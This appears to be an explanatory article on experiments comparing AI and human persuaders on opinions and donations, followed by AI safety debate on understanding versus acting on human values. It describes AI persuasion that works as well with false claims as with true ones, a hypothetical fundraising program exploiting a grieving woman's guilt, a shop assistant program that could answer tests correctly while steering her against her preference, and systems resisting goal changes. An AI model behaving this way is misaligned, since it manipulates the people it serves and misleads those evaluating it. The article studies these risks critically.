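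In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers, the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

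| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI system, see how much each of their old conversations had changed somebody's mind, and find out what the AI system would have written at any stage. The debaters' estimated effect rose by one point, which could have been chance. The AI systems remained 4.1 points ahead.

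In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away a £1 bonus is also easier than making a monthly payment from your own account.

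Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either AI or human persuaders.

### Motives or arguments

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI systems won by supplying more arguments rather than by working out what moved each person. The researchers had told the systems to persuade people by giving them information. The average AI message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater's was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half.

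When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

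The advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which divided people by such things as politics, personal background and psychology. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, listening or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. This is what we'd expect if the AI systems had arguments that work on most people.

But it doesn't rule out some modelling of individuals. Slowing the systems down also changed the length of their messages and the number of claims at the same time, and it made people feel less understood. A longer message has more room to answer a person's particular worry. Alternatively, a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to hit on one that matters to the listener, without knowing in advance which one. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation of why more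 claims persuade more is correct.

The donations are harder to explain. Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is again a general strategy. But earlier research found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically, so the result for opinions may not carry over to donations. People rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven possible reasons for giving that the researchers asked about, including emotion and a sense that the gift would make a difference, but they may have rated it highly on everything just because it had convinced them.

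A direct test would give some people arguments written for them during the conversation and others arguments written for somebody else, with the same number of claims in each. If both kinds worked equally well, the persuader's success would depend little on understanding the individual. Until someone runs a test like this, the experiments are good evidence that AI systems can influence people, but only weak evidence that they understand the people they influence.

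### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A persuader who understands someone's motives can use them against that person. Suppose Marta mentions to a fundraising program that her father has just died, and it infers that she feels guilty about not having visited him. The same inference could lead it to put off asking her for money or to suggest that a large gift would have made him proud.

AI safety writers have debated on internet forums how much this gap matters. An older worry was that a weak AI system wouldn't grasp what people value, and that a system strong enough to grasp it might resist any attempt to change its goals. After GPT-3 came out, one participant argued that a later system of the same kind would probably understand human values and not resist, because such systems had no goals of their own to defend. Another replied that the worry had never depended on AI being ignorant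 of human values, because getting a powerful system to act in a way that preserves what people value is a separate task from predicting it.

In one example from these debates, a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, and an AI system ought to mention the loss because she would care about it. Even one of the pessimists agreed that GPT-3 understood enough for problems like this. The optimists thought each such advance should count against the pessimists' view, but the pessimists thought good behaviour in a weak system was little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

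The optimists' best reply was that developers could connect the two tasks. If a model can predict what people value, developers can train another system to do whatever the model rates highly. This makes the knowledge useful, but training will also push the second system towards anything the model overrates, including things that few people have ever tried. The persuasion experiments show how ratings can mislead. People felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so training a system to produce that feeling would not favour true claims.

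It is also unclear which values a model should predict. One participant expected language models to learn from people both that lying is wrong and how to lie. Another thought they would learn what we think we want, which may differ from what we would want if we were more like the people we wish to be. For example, Marta believes in honesty but has lied to her brother about the paint. An accurate model of her would include both facts, but those facts alone would not determine whether it should help her tell him the truth or keep the secret.

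Tests of prediction can't reveal whether a system has such a reason. Suppose a paint shop's assistant program knows that Marta hates dark green, but the shop has told it to clear its dark green stock. When an examiner asks which colour Marta would prefer, the program answers white. The examiner would have to watch what it recommends when she comes in to buy paint to find out whether it respects her preference.
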